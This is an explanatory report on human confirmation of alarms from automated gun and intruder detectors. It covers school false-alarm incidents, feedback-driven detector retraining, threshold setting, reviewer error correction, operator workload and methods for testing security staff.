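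According to the complaint, at least six police cars came, and officers ordered all four teenagers to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. CBS News reports that officers searched only one of them. One officer allegedly thanked the teenagers for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem." If that is accurate, the officer knew the false alarm could easily have ended worse.

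The suit also alleges that the officers had the picture of Allen but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. Looking might not have stopped them, since Omnilert's staff had thought the image showed a gun. But it would at least have given the officers a reason to question the alarm, and they could have asked the school safety office what it had decided.

Engel asks why the ten police recipients didn't tell the responding officers that the object was a bag of crisps. The inspector general's report, as The Baltimore Banner describes it, says that ten police employees received the alert, but not that all ten identified the object. One of them may not have opened it. But according to the complaint, one of the three people who cancelled the alarm was a police sergeant, so somebody in the department knew the alarm was false before the department sent officers.

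The schools and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit. In 2025 the police said their officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may fairly defend the individual officers, but it does not explain why they had such poor information. The superintendent of schools at the time said the program had worked as intended by raising an alert for people to check.

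Omnilert apologised to the students for what they had gone through and said it would respond in court. It said the schools' reviewers had cancelled the alert within about two minutes and that everyone who received the alert had been notified of the cancellation. It added that a cancelled alert "must stay canceled". The inspector general's account of the phone screen partly answers this, because sending a notice doesn't ensure that anyone reads it.

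### Should a reviewer pass on a doubtful alarm?

Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that its system passes every possible gun to human reviewers because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". This policy is sensible when the next person to see the image is another reviewer. If one doubtful image in 100 showed a real gun, most people would accept that second reviewers had to spend a few minutes on each of the 99 false alarms to find it.

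The argument is weaker when the next step is an emergency response. In December 2025, reviewers at ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, forwarded an image of a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida with a possible rifle. The student was holding a clarinet. The school went into lockdown and police came. ZeroEyes defended the decision as the safer choice in a doubtful case.

Critics such as Engel reply that a false alarm is itself dangerous. He says the students at Kenwood were lucky that nobody ran or was shot. On this view, sending police "to be safe" moves some of the risk from the possible victims of a school shooting to the student in the picture.

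Each side is right about one of the two dangers, and the answer depends on how large each danger is. Suppose again that one in 100 doubtful images shows a real gun. Sending police to every image would then produce 99 armed responses to harmless students for each real gun. If one in 1,000 of those responses ended with police shooting someone, there would be about 0.1 police shootings for each gun found. The policy would lead to more deaths than it prevented unless finding a gun prevented, on average, at least 0.1 shootings of similar severity. Many guns that students bring to school are never fired, but a single school shooting can kill several people. Neither side has reliable figures for both risks.

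A reviewer can also check further before cancelling an alarm or calling armed police. She can watch a few more seconds of video or ask someone nearby what the student is carrying. She shouldn't wait if the student is pointing a rifle at a classroom. But if she has only a still image of a long object in a corridor, she has good reason to watch the next ten seconds before calling the police, and a patrol robot can move to get a better view.

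The word "verified" adds to the problem. Omnilert's spokesman used it for an image that the company's staff had forwarded so that the schools could decide, but a principal who hears the word could reasonably think that someone has confirmed a gun. "Possible gun, not yet reviewed by the school" would be clearer. If each reviewer passes on doubtful alarms expecting the next one to catch mistakes, the last reviewer needs to know that nobody else will check the alarm.

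### When there is no alarm to confirm

On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria and then himself. The school also had Omnilert, but the software didn't raise an alarm about his gun. School officials said he was too far from the cameras for the system to get an accurate read.

The reviewers could not have corrected this because they had no image to review. Fixing it requires better camera coverage, a more sensitive detector, or a separate way to raise the alarm, such as a panic button or a witness who calls the police. Patrol robots are more prone to this problem than fixed cameras, because a robot in the loading bay can't see the front door.

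Antioch is also a reason not to judge these systems by Kenwood alone. A school that raised the software's alarm threshold in response to Kenwood could miss more guns.

### Which failures can a human check repair?

The failures at the three schools happened at different points, so they need different remedies:

| Where it failed | What happened | What confirmation can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, false alarm | The software flagged crisps at Kenwood and a clarinet at Lawton Chiles | A reviewer can dismiss the alarm, as three did at Kenwood |
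| Detector, missed threat | The software raised no alarm about the gun at Antioch | Nothing, because no alarm reaches the reviewer |
| Reviewer | Vendor staff approved harmless images at Kenwood and Lawton Chiles | A second reviewer with more time or information can catch the mistake |
| Communication | The principal at Kenwood acted on a cancelled alarm | Very little, unless the cancellation also reaches everyone who can call police |
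| Response | Officers at Kenwood pointed guns at students | Only as much as the reviewers' verdict and doubts reach the officers |

At Kenwood, the second check had already given the right answer, so a third reviewer would not have helped. A phone call would probably have been the simplest fix. Before sending officers to a gun alarm, or while they are on their way, a police dispatcher could call the school safety office and ask whether the alarm is still active. The call need not delay the officers, and at Kenwood the office had known the answer for 15 minutes.

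## How do operators' verdicts change the detector, and what can go wrong?

A robot that mistakes steam from a vent for an intruder will probably do so again the next night. Some systems therefore use operators' verdicts to adjust the detector, a process called reclassification. This can spare operators hundreds of unnecessary checks, but a wrong verdict affects future alarms as well as the current one.

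### From a verdict to a changed detector

*Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a video surveillance system that uploads a clip of 5 to 10 seconds when it detects a possible anomaly. The upload notifies a user and creates a record with a link to the clip, an ID and a field for the user's label. The system then uses validated labels to update the detection model.

A site can use stored labels in four ways:

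| Use | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Site rule | The software silences one known cause | Ignore heat from the east vent between 2 and 4 a.m. |
| Changed threshold | The detector needs more or less evidence to raise an alarm | Require a score of 0.7 instead of 0.6 |
| Model of dismissals | A second program predicts what operators would dismiss and holds it back | Suppress alarms about foxes |
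| Retraining | The detector learns from its false alarms | Add clips of flapping tarpaulins to the training data |

A site rule is the easiest to understand and undo, but it won't help with a similar vent in another building. Retraining may help with both vents, but it can also change how the detector treats scenes nobody had considered.

In 2018, Gupta and colleagues proposed using the third method in robots. The operator would see every alert at first, and a simple model would gradually learn which ones she dismissed. They noted that researchers had explored this in security but had hardly tried it in robotics. The weakness is that such a model predicts the operator's behaviour, not whether a threat is real. If she dismisses too many alarms at the end of a long shift, it will learn to suppress those too.

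Engineers retraining a detector call its false alarms "hard negatives", meaning harmless scenes that it easily mistakes for threats. *Cerberus* (2025) uses them in video anomaly detection. A fast filter picks out suspicious frames, and a slower vision-language model checks them. The system uses the frames the model clears to write better rules for the filter, which then discards more harmless frames by itself. People validate the ambiguous cases and can turn one example into a general rule about what counts as abnormal.

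The first of those loops relies on a model's verdict, so if the model misses a crime, that verdict could train the filter to discard similar scenes. Cavasin and colleagues tested four small vision-language models on crime footage, and the models missed between 5% and 75% of the frames that showed the crime.

The home-camera companies Wyze and Ring told the Wall Street Journal, in the article that Hindustan Times republished, that customers' responses help improve their AI alerts. Even so, the woman in Houston whose camera mistook brake lights for a house fire kept getting the same false alert, though the article doesn't report whether she had marked the earlier ones as wrong. A company that serves millions of homes with one model may be slow to fix a problem with one driveway, whereas a rule for that site could fix it the same day.

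### Teaching a detector what is harmless

*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) tested a way to correct a detector without retraining it. The test used photographs of factory products and a detector called PatchCore, which stores examples of what normal products look like. PatchCore divides each new picture into 784 patches and measures how far each one is from the nine most similar stored patches. The patch with the greatest distance determines the picture's score.

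A correction works as follows:

1. A reviewer looks at a picture that the detector flagged and judges it normal.
2. The software compares the picture's 784 patches with those in memory.
3. It adds only the unfamiliar patches, meaning those further from memory than the typical patch of a normal picture.
4. It recalculates the alarm threshold and scores the pictures again.

*A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar method for video, in which the detector compares new footage with its nearest stored examples and sends anything anomalous to a person to label. On patrol, a correction could add the steaming vent to the robot's stored examples, so that it would no longer flag similar heat.

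Abbas and colleagues measured the results on pictures that nobody had corrected. They report AUROC, the chance that a random defective picture scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column below converts this into false alarms, assuming that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width and that the threshold keeps recall at 90%:

| Product | Patches added | AUROC before and after | Normal pictures flagged, before and after |
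|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | All | 0.826 → 0.972 | 48% → 8% |
| Toothbrush | Unfamiliar only | 0.826 → 0.927 | 48% → 22% |
| Grid pattern | All | 0.866 → 0.819 | 39% → 50% |
| Grid pattern | Unfamiliar only | 0.866 → 0.835 | 39% → 46% |

The toothbrush detector needed only about 13 reviews on average. It had started with few examples of normal toothbrushes, so each correction filled a gap. When the software added only unfamiliar patches, the detectors for four of the 15 products tested improved significantly, and one, for the grid, got significantly worse. When it added every patch, four got significantly worse.

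Results on the pictures people had reviewed kept improving even for the products that got worse, because the software now held copies of parts of those pictures. An engineer who tests a robot only on clips that operators have already labelled could similarly think a worsening detector is getting better.

Learning from missed defects was much harder. Deleting memory entries that resembled a missed defect made almost no difference. Storing confirmed defects in a second memory made detection much worse for two of the three products tested. This method can therefore train a detector to ignore harmless things, but it can't do much about the threats the detector misses.

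The reviewer in these tests was simulated and always gave the right answer. The products were also photographed under controlled conditions. A patrol robot sees the same aisle from many angles and in different light, so it would probably need more corrections for each harmless object.

### Changing the threshold while protecting recall

A simple system might raise the alarm threshold a little whenever the operator dismisses an alarm. This would reduce false alarms, but nothing would stop the threshold from rising above the scores of real threats.

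Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, designed a method that limits missed threats first and reduces false alarms second. They tested it on image classifiers, where an anomaly is a picture of a kind that the classifier wasn't trained on. The user chooses the largest share of anomalies that the system may miss, which was 5% in the tests. (The paper calls this share the "false positive rate", the reverse of what the term means in security.)

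The method has five steps:

1. Send every event to a person, and record its score and the person's label.
2. For each possible threshold, estimate the share of anomalies it would miss. Add a margin for error, which shrinks as people find more anomalies.
3. Choose the threshold that raises the fewest alarms while keeping the estimate plus the margin at 5% or less.
4. From then on, send a person every flagged event and a random 20% of the others. Count each anomaly found in that 20% five times, to stand in for those that nobody checked.
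5. Update the estimate and the threshold after each event.

In one simulation, the scores of anomalies and harmless events followed two overlapping bell curves. From those curves, we can work out how a common fixed threshold compares with the one that the method gradually approaches:

| | Recall | Harmless events flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 89% | 5% |
| Threshold after feedback | 95% | 11% |

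Here feedback improved recall but also caused more false alarms. When the researchers left out the margin for error, the system missed more anomalies than the user had allowed.

Retraining the detector as well can reduce that drawback. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) used people's labels to update both the threshold and the model that produces the scores. In a standard set of image tests, it missed fewer than 5% of anomalies as long as the kind of anomaly stayed the same, while fixed thresholds missed 32% to 91%. In some tests, it also cleared over 40% more harmless images than changing the threshold alone did.

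Both methods need many real anomalies to learn from, which is a serious problem for patrol robots. In the simulation, Vishwakarma and colleagues' method had to send every event to a person for the first 1,770 events when 20% were anomalies, and for the first 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both totals include about 354 anomalies. If one patrol event in 1,000 is a threat, the robot would need about 354,000 events to encounter that many. At 10,000 events a month, an operator would have to check every event for almost three years.

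A site could stage threats to collect examples faster. But a threshold based on examples of guards pretending to be burglars might not suit real burglars, who try harder not to be seen.

### Missing and wrong labels

Suppose the 10,000 events in the main theoretical example occur over one month. The operator then dismisses about 191 of the robot's 209 alarms. Her verdicts have three faults as training data.

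Events that raise no alarm get no label. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) calls this one-sided feedback, because people label false alarms but not the events the detector missed. Here, about 9,790 events a month go unlabelled, and they contain one threat every two months on average. Checking a random 20% of them, as Vishwakarma and colleagues do, would mean watching almost 2,000 clips a month to find one missed threat every ten months.

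Dismissed alarms do get a label, but no guard goes to check it, so a wrong one usually stays wrong.

Some of her labels will also be wrong. About one of her 191 dismissals each month is a real threat. That one error mislabels 10% of the real threats that the robot flagged, even though 99.5% of her dismissals are correct, which is high accuracy for training labels.

One wrong label does more damage when the detector's memory is small. In Abbas and colleagues' system, labelling a defective product as normal could add up to 784 patches to the memory. That is about 6.5% of a mature memory of 12,000 patches, but about ten times the 78 patches in a memory built from only ten pictures. A newly installed robot may be similarly vulnerable, and its operators will also be new to it.

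### When the system silences a real threat

A wrong dismissal does more harm if the system then silences similar events. Suppose three of the 9.5 threats that the robot flags each month are burglars in work clothes. The operator takes about one of the three for a contractor and dismisses the alarm, but she recognises the other two. She also dismisses many alarms about real contractors. The system notices the pattern and stops raising alarms about people in work clothes, which cuts false alarms by half:

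| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms to review | 209 | 106 |
| Real threats flagged | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Real threats confirmed | 8.55 | 6.5 |
| Dispatches to false alarms | 10 | 5 |
| Precision of dispatches | 46% | 57% |
| System recall | 85.5% | 65% |

The operator used to miss one of the three burglars in work clothes each month, and now the system misses all three. Yet almost everything the site manager can see has improved. Guards make fewer wasted trips, and a larger share of their trips lead to a real intruder. The operator has half as many alarms to check and confirms every real threat that reaches her.

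Her later verdicts can't correct the mistake, because the robot no longer shows her anyone in work clothes. If burglars notice this, they can avoid an alarm by wearing a high-visibility vest.

Random mistakes would be less dangerous. If she had dismissed one burglar because she sneezed during the clip, the system would have had no pattern to learn from. The worst errors are those she repeats about the same sort of person, place or time, because they look like a useful rule.

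### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

A site can estimate how many alarms were real even if its reviewer is sometimes wrong. The Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from medical testing, does this:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The observed share is the share of alarms that the reviewer judged real. Sensitivity is her recall. Specificity is the share of harmless events that she calls harmless, or one minus her false-positive rate.

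Suppose she judges 12% of a sample of alarms to be real, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95:

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 8.2%

We can check this by calculating how many alarms she would report if 8.2% were real. She would recognise nine-tenths of the real ones, which is 7.4% of all alarms, and wrongly accept 5% of the harmless ones, which is 4.6% of all alarms. These add up to the 12% she reported.

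When threats are rare, the corrected share depends heavily on the operator's specificity. If hers were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the corrected share would be only 2.5%. Suppose the site tested her on 100 harmless clips and she judged 95 correctly. Her true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.89 to 0.98, so the corrected share could be from about 1% to 11%.

The correction also doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. It can improve a manager's estimate of the robot's precision, but someone has to review individual alarms again to fix the labels before retraining.

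### A factory that tested its reviewer

*From Alarms to Probabilities* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this correction in a refrigerator compressor factory. Four detectors analysed the vibration of 46,023 compressors over ten production days. The system raised alarms on 8.9% of them and sorted those into high, medium and low risk.

A trained reviewer then listened to 1,161 recordings while looking at a picture of the sound. These included every unit in the top tier and samples from the others. The researchers also included 200 units that had raised no alarm, so they could estimate what the detectors missed:

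| Group | Reviewed | Judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 461 | 25.2% |
| Medium risk | 200 | 13.8% |
| Low risk | 200 | 26.1% |
| Sent for a later recheck, without an alarm | 100 | 7.4% |
| No alarm | 200 | 13.3% |

The percentages leave out recordings the reviewer couldn't decide on, and "faulty" includes unusable recordings that needed another test. The top tier's fault share was less than twice that of units without an alarm and slightly below that of the low-risk tier.

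To test how reliable these verdicts were, Feng and colleagues gave the reviewer 50 difficult, unlabelled recordings, half from compressors with deliberately created faults and half from normal ones. The reviewer couldn't decide on ten. Of the other 40, the reviewer correctly identified 19 of 21 from faulty compressors (sensitivity 0.905) but only 8 of 19 from normal ones (specificity 0.421).

The specificity can't be that low for ordinary units, or the reviewer would have judged more than half of the normal compressors faulty, not 13.3%. For the group without alarms, the researchers therefore assumed that the reviewer wrongly judged 5–10% of normal units faulty. The correction then gives a true fault share of 4–10%. Allowing for the small sample widens the range to 1–14%.

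Even at the corrected share of 4% to 10%, the 41,451 compressors without an alarm would include about 1,700 to 4,000 faulty ones. Together with the corrected shares for the alarms, this suggests that the detectors caught only about 18% to 28% of faulty compressors. A factory that reviewed only the alarms would not have discovered how many the detectors missed.

The review also led to better ranking rules. Two detectors had agreed on most units in the old top tier, but both reacted to the same harmless knocks and corrupted recordings. Feng and colleagues rewrote the ranking to give more weight to a regular high-pitched noise, which was a better sign of a fault. The estimated share of faulty units in the top tier rose from 25.2% to 66.8%, with no change to the detectors. The new tier contains 320 units instead of 461, and its estimate comes from only 56 reviewed units. They also used the same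 reviews to write the rules and to measure their success, so the true improvement may be smaller.

### How much of this applies to patrol?

A security site could copy the study's design by reviewing some events that raised no alarm and testing its reviewer on clips with known answers. The study's fault shares won't apply to a security site because they come from one reviewer on one production line. A compressor is also easier to check than an intruder, since the factory can test it again the next day.

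Threats are also far rarer on patrol. In the main example, a month's 9,790 unflagged events include an average of 0.5 real threats, but a reviewer who wrongly suspected 5% of harmless clips would report about 490. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover so small a number from so many mistakes. A site would learn more about what the robot misses by starting from theft reports, forced doors and guards' discoveries, then looking back at what the robot recorded.

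### Auditing dismissed alarms and silent periods

Dismissed alarms are much easier to audit. At 20 seconds each, a second person could check all 191 of the month's dismissals in a little over an hour. Checking a random 20 would take seven minutes but would have only a 10% chance of including the one real threat. A larger site that can't check every dismissal should choose its sample at random, since auditing only the alarms with high scores would miss threats with low scores.

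Like any second reviewer, the auditor shouldn't see the operator's verdict. She also needs more information than the operator had, such as a list of the contractors who signed in that night.

Random audits of silent periods will rarely catch an intruder, but they can show that a camera has been pointing at a wall for a week or that a silencing rule covers more than anyone intended. The system has to keep recording the events it silences so that the auditor can sample them separately. If a rule hides people in work clothes, the evidence will be far more common among those events than in ordinary footage of empty aisles.

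### Expiry dates for silencing rules

A silencing rule should cover one cause, in one place, for a limited time. "Ignore heat from the east vent until 1 December" is safer than "ignore heat near the east wall", which could suppress an alarm about a person standing there. When the rule expires, the alarm returns, and an operator checks whether the vent is still the cause and can renew the rule if it is.

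This causes an occasional false alarm but limits the damage from a mistake. In the work-clothes example, if the rule expired after a month, alarms about those burglars would reach the operator again. She would probably recognise two of the next three burglars, which would show that the rule was unsafe. The expiry date would achieve nothing if the system renewed the rule automatically because she had dismissed most of the earlier alarms.

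Rules for contractors could expire when the job ends. Rules for permanent features, such as a hot pipe, could last longer, but the site should review them whenever someone moves equipment or changes the robot's route.

### Testing an update on stored threats

Before installing a retrained detector, engineers can run both the old and new versions on stored clips of real and staged threats. They must keep these clips out of the training data, because a detector can do well on clips it was trained on and still get worse on others. If the new version misses a threat that the old one caught, the engineers should find out why before the robot uses it.

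If a new detector catches all of 60 stored threats, we can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 95%, but only for threats like those in the set. Results on 60 clips of men walking upright, for example, are weak evidence that it would detect someone crawling under a shelf. The set should also include any real threats that operators wrongly dismissed, because retraining is most likely to make the detector miss those.

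The set needs new clips as threats change. When Yamada and colleagues switched to a different kind of anomaly, their retrained detector at first missed more anomalies than a detector in which only the threshold had adapted, because it had become specialised in the old kind. It recovered as people labelled the new anomalies, but the detector on a patrol robot that sees ten threats a month would take much longer to recover. The site should therefore keep the previous version of the detector ready to reinstall.

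## How can a site set and test confirmation so that detection is kept?

A detector can pass every test on stored clips and still make a site less safe, for example by raising more alarms than the operators have time to judge. The alarm threshold, the number of operators and the response to each alarm affect one another, so a site needs to choose them together and test the whole arrangement.

### How long does an alarm wait?

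Suppose one operator receives 60 alarms an hour and spends an average of 45 seconds on each. She could judge 80 an hour, so she is busy 75% of the time. Alarms still have to wait, because they arrive at random and some take longer than others. The standard formula for a single queue gives:

average time from alarm to verdict = 1 ÷ (80 − 60) hours = 3 minutes

The alarm waits two and a quarter minutes before the operator spends 45 seconds judging it. At 80 alarms an hour, judging them takes all her time, so she can't catch up after a busy spell and the queue grows without limit.

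A verdict that comes too late for guards to reach the intruder is a lost detection, even if it is correct. Suppose the operator's verdict is useful only within four minutes of the alarm:

| Alarms per hour | Operator busy | Average time to verdict | Verdicts that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 1 minute | 2% |
| 40 | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 7% |
| 60 | 75% | 3 minutes | 26% |
| 70 | 88% | 6 minutes | 51% |

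If she had only one minute, as in the example at the start, 72% of her verdicts would be late at 60 alarms an hour.

The model assumes that she takes alarms in order and that her handling times vary widely. If every alarm took 45 seconds, the average time at 60 alarms an hour would fall to just under two minutes. But real alarms often come in bursts, which make the wait longer. For example, a storm can set off several robots at once.

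If operators review urgent alarms first, and these make up a tenth of all alarms, the average time for urgent alarms falls from 3 minutes to about 1.4, and the others wait only about 11 seconds longer. This works only if the software correctly identifies which alarms are urgent.

The operator can also work faster when the queue is long. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* uses a model in which each second spent on one clip adds to the loss from delay for every clip waiting behind it, which favours shorter looks when many are waiting. The model assumes this loss grows at a steady rate, but an intruder alarm may lose most of its value at the moment when guards can no longer arrive in time.

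### Choosing the threshold and the staff together

In the main theoretical example, loosening the robot's threshold raised its recall from 95% to 99% but produced 2.9 times as many alarms. Suppose a control room receives 20 alarms an hour at the original threshold and 58 at the looser one. Its operators confirm 90% of the real threats they judge, and any verdict after four minutes counts as a miss:

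| Threshold | Operators | Verdicts that come too late | System recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2% | 84% |
| Original | 2 | Under 1% | 85% |
| Loosened | 1 | 24% | 68% |
| Loosened | 2 | Under 1% | 88% |

Loosening the threshold alone cuts recall by 16 percentage points, and hiring a second operator alone raises it by only one point, so a manager who tried each change separately would probably reject both. Together they raise recall by four points, though guards also go to about three times as many false alarms.

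The time limit is part of the same choice. If a stronger door gave the single operator six minutes instead of four to confirm an alarm, system recall with the robot at its looser setting would rise from 68% to 79%.

A control room can watch for overload by measuring how many alarms arrive and how long they wait. A standard from the Department of Energy (2016), which oversees US nuclear weapons sites, includes rating scales for alarm frequency, operators' other duties and the average time to acknowledge an alarm. A patrol site should also record how long operators take to reach a verdict, because an operator can acknowledge an alarm in two seconds and judge it five minutes later.

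### Matching the response to the certainty

An operator who can only ignore an alarm or call armed police will make serious mistakes in doubtful cases. She needs options in between, such as sending the robot closer or asking an unarmed guard to look.

The right step depends on how likely the threat is and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a burglary costs $20,000 if nobody responds. A guard's visit prevents half of that loss, and a police response prevents all of it. A wasted guard visit costs $50, and a false police response does $500 of harm on average.

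Sending a guard is then worthwhile if the chance of a real threat is above about 0.5%. Calling the police instead is worthwhile only above about 4%. If a false police response does $5,000 of harm, the police threshold rises to 33%. An unreviewed alarm from the original robot has a 4.5% chance of being real, which easily justifies sending a guard but is far below 33%. An alarm the operator has confirmed has a 46% chance of being real, which is high enough to justify calling the police.

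These chances have to come from records of past alarms, not from the detector's own certainty score.

The intermediate steps have drawbacks too. *Alarm Assessment*, a set of training slides, notes that a guard can observe the scene directly and delay an intruder, but may take significant time to arrive. Sites that rely on guards' visits can also tolerate very few nuisance alarms. An unarmed guard may meet someone with a weapon, so an operator who clearly sees a rifle should call the police at once.

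Sending the robot for a closer look also takes up the operator's time. If one alarm in ten needs an extra 30 seconds, her average handling time rises from 45 to 48 seconds. At 60 alarms an hour, that raises the average time to a verdict from three minutes to four. She can avoid most of that delay by judging other alarms while the robot moves.

### Should dismissal be harder than confirmation?

For the most serious alarms, such as a possible gun, a site could require two people to agree before dismissing the alarm. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* describes a similar safeguard for sensors in a nuclear plant design. An operator can't change the status of a detection point unless the operator in a second alarm station agrees, which makes it harder for one person to switch off a sensor, by mistake or on purpose.

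Requiring a second person to approve every dismissal would take a lot of work. At 60 alarms an hour, an operator like the one in the main example dismisses about 55, and checking those would take a colleague 41 minutes of each hour. Checking only the most serious tenth of them would take about four minutes an hour.

The objection to this rule is that it produces more false alarms in the cases where they do the most harm. As the section on theory showed, if two independent reviewers must agree to dismiss an alarm, they let through about twice as many false alarms as one reviewer would. If armed police responded whenever reviewers disagreed about a possible gun, more harmless students would face drawn weapons. An operator might also confirm a doubtful alarm just to avoid having to find a colleague.

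A site can reduce this problem by also making it harder to call armed police. The operator would have to state what she saw, such as "a man holding a rifle by the east door". If she can't, and her colleague won't agree to dismiss the alarm, they would send the robot closer or phone someone nearby. The second opinion needn't take long. At Kenwood High School, three officials reviewed and cancelled the alarm within about two minutes.

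### What airports learn from fictional threats

Airports have the most experience testing operators during normal work. Their software projects recorded images of guns, bombs and knives into X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, she has to examine the bag again with the projected image removed. EU rules require extra training for screeners who find too few of the projected threats, and some airports tie rewards or penalties to the results.

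*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the X-ray checkpoints.

Screeners who found more projected threats also found more real ones. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on projected threats had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance of finding the item to about 85%. A site can therefore use projected threats to identify operators who need help.

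Projected images are less useful for measuring how many real threats get through. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests but a larger share of the projected ones, and their score on projections rose to about 90% during the study. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of that rise came from better skill and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 pictures each, and the average screener saw 345 projections every six months. At that rate, a screener who stayed for the full four years must have seen some pictures more than once.

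Some projections also look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes threats that appear to pass through the heel of a shoe or to float at an angle beside a flat laptop. A screener can learn to spot these mistakes without getting better at finding bombs.

Buser and colleagues warn that the feedback can also mislead screeners, because a screener who reports a threat and learns that it wasn't a projected image may assume that the bag is safe. They recommend keeping covert tests for this reason, and because projections can't test how well staff search a bag or a passenger.

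A patrol site could use both recorded and live tests. Its software could insert a recorded clip of an intruder into the operator's queue, which would test her judgment cheaply. But if she turns the robot's camera or speaks through its loudspeaker, she will notice that the recording doesn't respond. A person who walks through the warehouse can test the robot, the radio link, the operator and the guards together.

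The difficulty of the tests matters as much as their number. The airport's quality team graded each covert test by complexity. For an average screener looking for a gun at one type of checkpoint, the study's model implies a detection rate of about 82% in the simplest tests and 35% in the most complex. A site could report either figure as its recall depending on which tests it ran, so it should publish the mix of easy and hard tests with the result.

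### How nuclear sites test sensors and guards

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023) describes weekly and half-yearly tests of the sensors around a nuclear site. Each week, a guard crosses every zone, in random order if possible, and every crossing should set off an alarm. The guard tells the alarm stations beforehand, which is sensible for checking sensors but means the test can't show whether an operator would have believed the alarm without being told about the test.

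In the harder half-yearly test, testers choose the weakest spot in each zone and try to get through by walking, running, crawling or jumping, preferably also in bad weather. The goal, as in Sandia's training notes, is 90% detection with 95% confidence, which takes 30 detections in 30 attempts.

The draft allows a sensor to pass with one miss in 40 tests or two in 50. Those results give about 92% and 89% confidence, short of the stated goal of 95%, which would take 46 tests with one miss or 61 with two. The draft is meant to replace a 1997 guide that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* called "technically out of date".

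The Department of Energy tests people as well as equipment. Its *Physical Security Systems Assessment Guide* (2016) includes tests of sensors, cameras, and alarm processing and display. The companion *Protective Force Assessment Guide* (2016) and the department's *EA-20 Appraisal Guide* (2025) both name an "Alarm Response and Assessment Performance Test".

A test of people is unreliable if they know what is coming. In June 2003, guards at the Y-12 nuclear complex faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious, and investigators found that two of the guards had watched the simulations the day before. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) concluded that the results were "tainted".

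Current and former guards told the investigators that such cheating went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had revealed which building the attackers would target, and guards had taken the batteries out of the gear that registered simulated gunshots. The investigators found these accounts credible but had no documents to support them, and two employees named by witnesses denied taking part.

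The problem returned after the real break-in at Y-12 in July 2012. Friedman (2012), in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*, reported to the department that test materials had been compromised during the inspection that followed.

The guards' employer helped plan the 2003 tests, and the inspector general recommended reconsidering this arrangement. A robot company likewise shouldn't choose the clips that test its own operators. Someone outside the control room should pick the times and scenarios, and if operators suddenly get a run of perfect scores, the site should check whether test details leaked.

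### A trial of three arrangements

To find out whether confirmation works, a site has to compare it with something. The most useful trial would put the same staged and natural events through three arrangements:

1. **Detector alone:** a guard goes to every alarm.
2. **Detector with confirmation:** a guard goes only if the operator doesn't dismiss the alarm.
3. **Confirmation with feedback:** operators learn which of their verdicts were wrong, and engineers use corrected verdicts to adjust the detector.

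The site can test the first two arrangements on the same alarms. The operator judges each alarm, but an unarmed guard goes to look even if she dismisses it. The site then learns what each arrangement would have done and whether the operator was right. In the main example, this would add about 190 guard visits a month.

In this phase, the operator may take less care because she knows a wrong dismissal will do no damage. Guards who visit every alarm may also start to ignore them, an effect the trial should measure. The site therefore needs a second phase in which her decision determines whether guards are sent. It could choose at random the weeks in which to use confirmation, send guards straight to every alarm in the other weeks, and audit the dismissals in the confirmation weeks.

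Testing feedback requires separate groups of operators, because operators can't unlearn what they learned from it when the site switches to a week without it. The site could assign operators to the groups at random, then run the original and adjusted detectors on the same recorded video. That video should show events that were not used to make the adjustment.

For each arrangement, the site would measure:

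| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Recall | Staged threats that got a response in time, out of all staged threats, including those the robot missed |
| False dispatches | Visits to harmless events, with guards and police counted separately |
| Delay | Time from the threat's appearance to the verdict and to the guard's arrival, and the share that came too late |
| Harm | People stopped, searched, restrained, threatened with a weapon or injured, and how long each stop lasted |

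A site has to measure harm in unstaged events, because an employee who plays a burglar expects a guard to stop him. Someone from outside the security team should also interview the people who were stopped, since a guard may record "a brief conversation" when a cleaner remembers being held against a wall.

Nobody should send a volunteer with a fake gun past a camera whose alarms could bring armed police. A site can use recorded clips to test how operators judge guns, as long as the software can't pass the resulting alarms to the police.

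### How many staged threats are enough?

The number depends on what the site wants to know. To show that confirmation loses no more than 5% of the threats the robot flags, it needs 59 staged threats without a single loss. If the true loss were 5%, the chance of that result would be:

0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 4.8%

A perfect score therefore rules out a loss above 5% with 95% confidence. But a good operator who dismisses only 1% of real threats still has a 45% chance of failing the test by dismissing at least one of the 59. If she dismisses exactly one, the site needs 93 threats in total to support the same claim.

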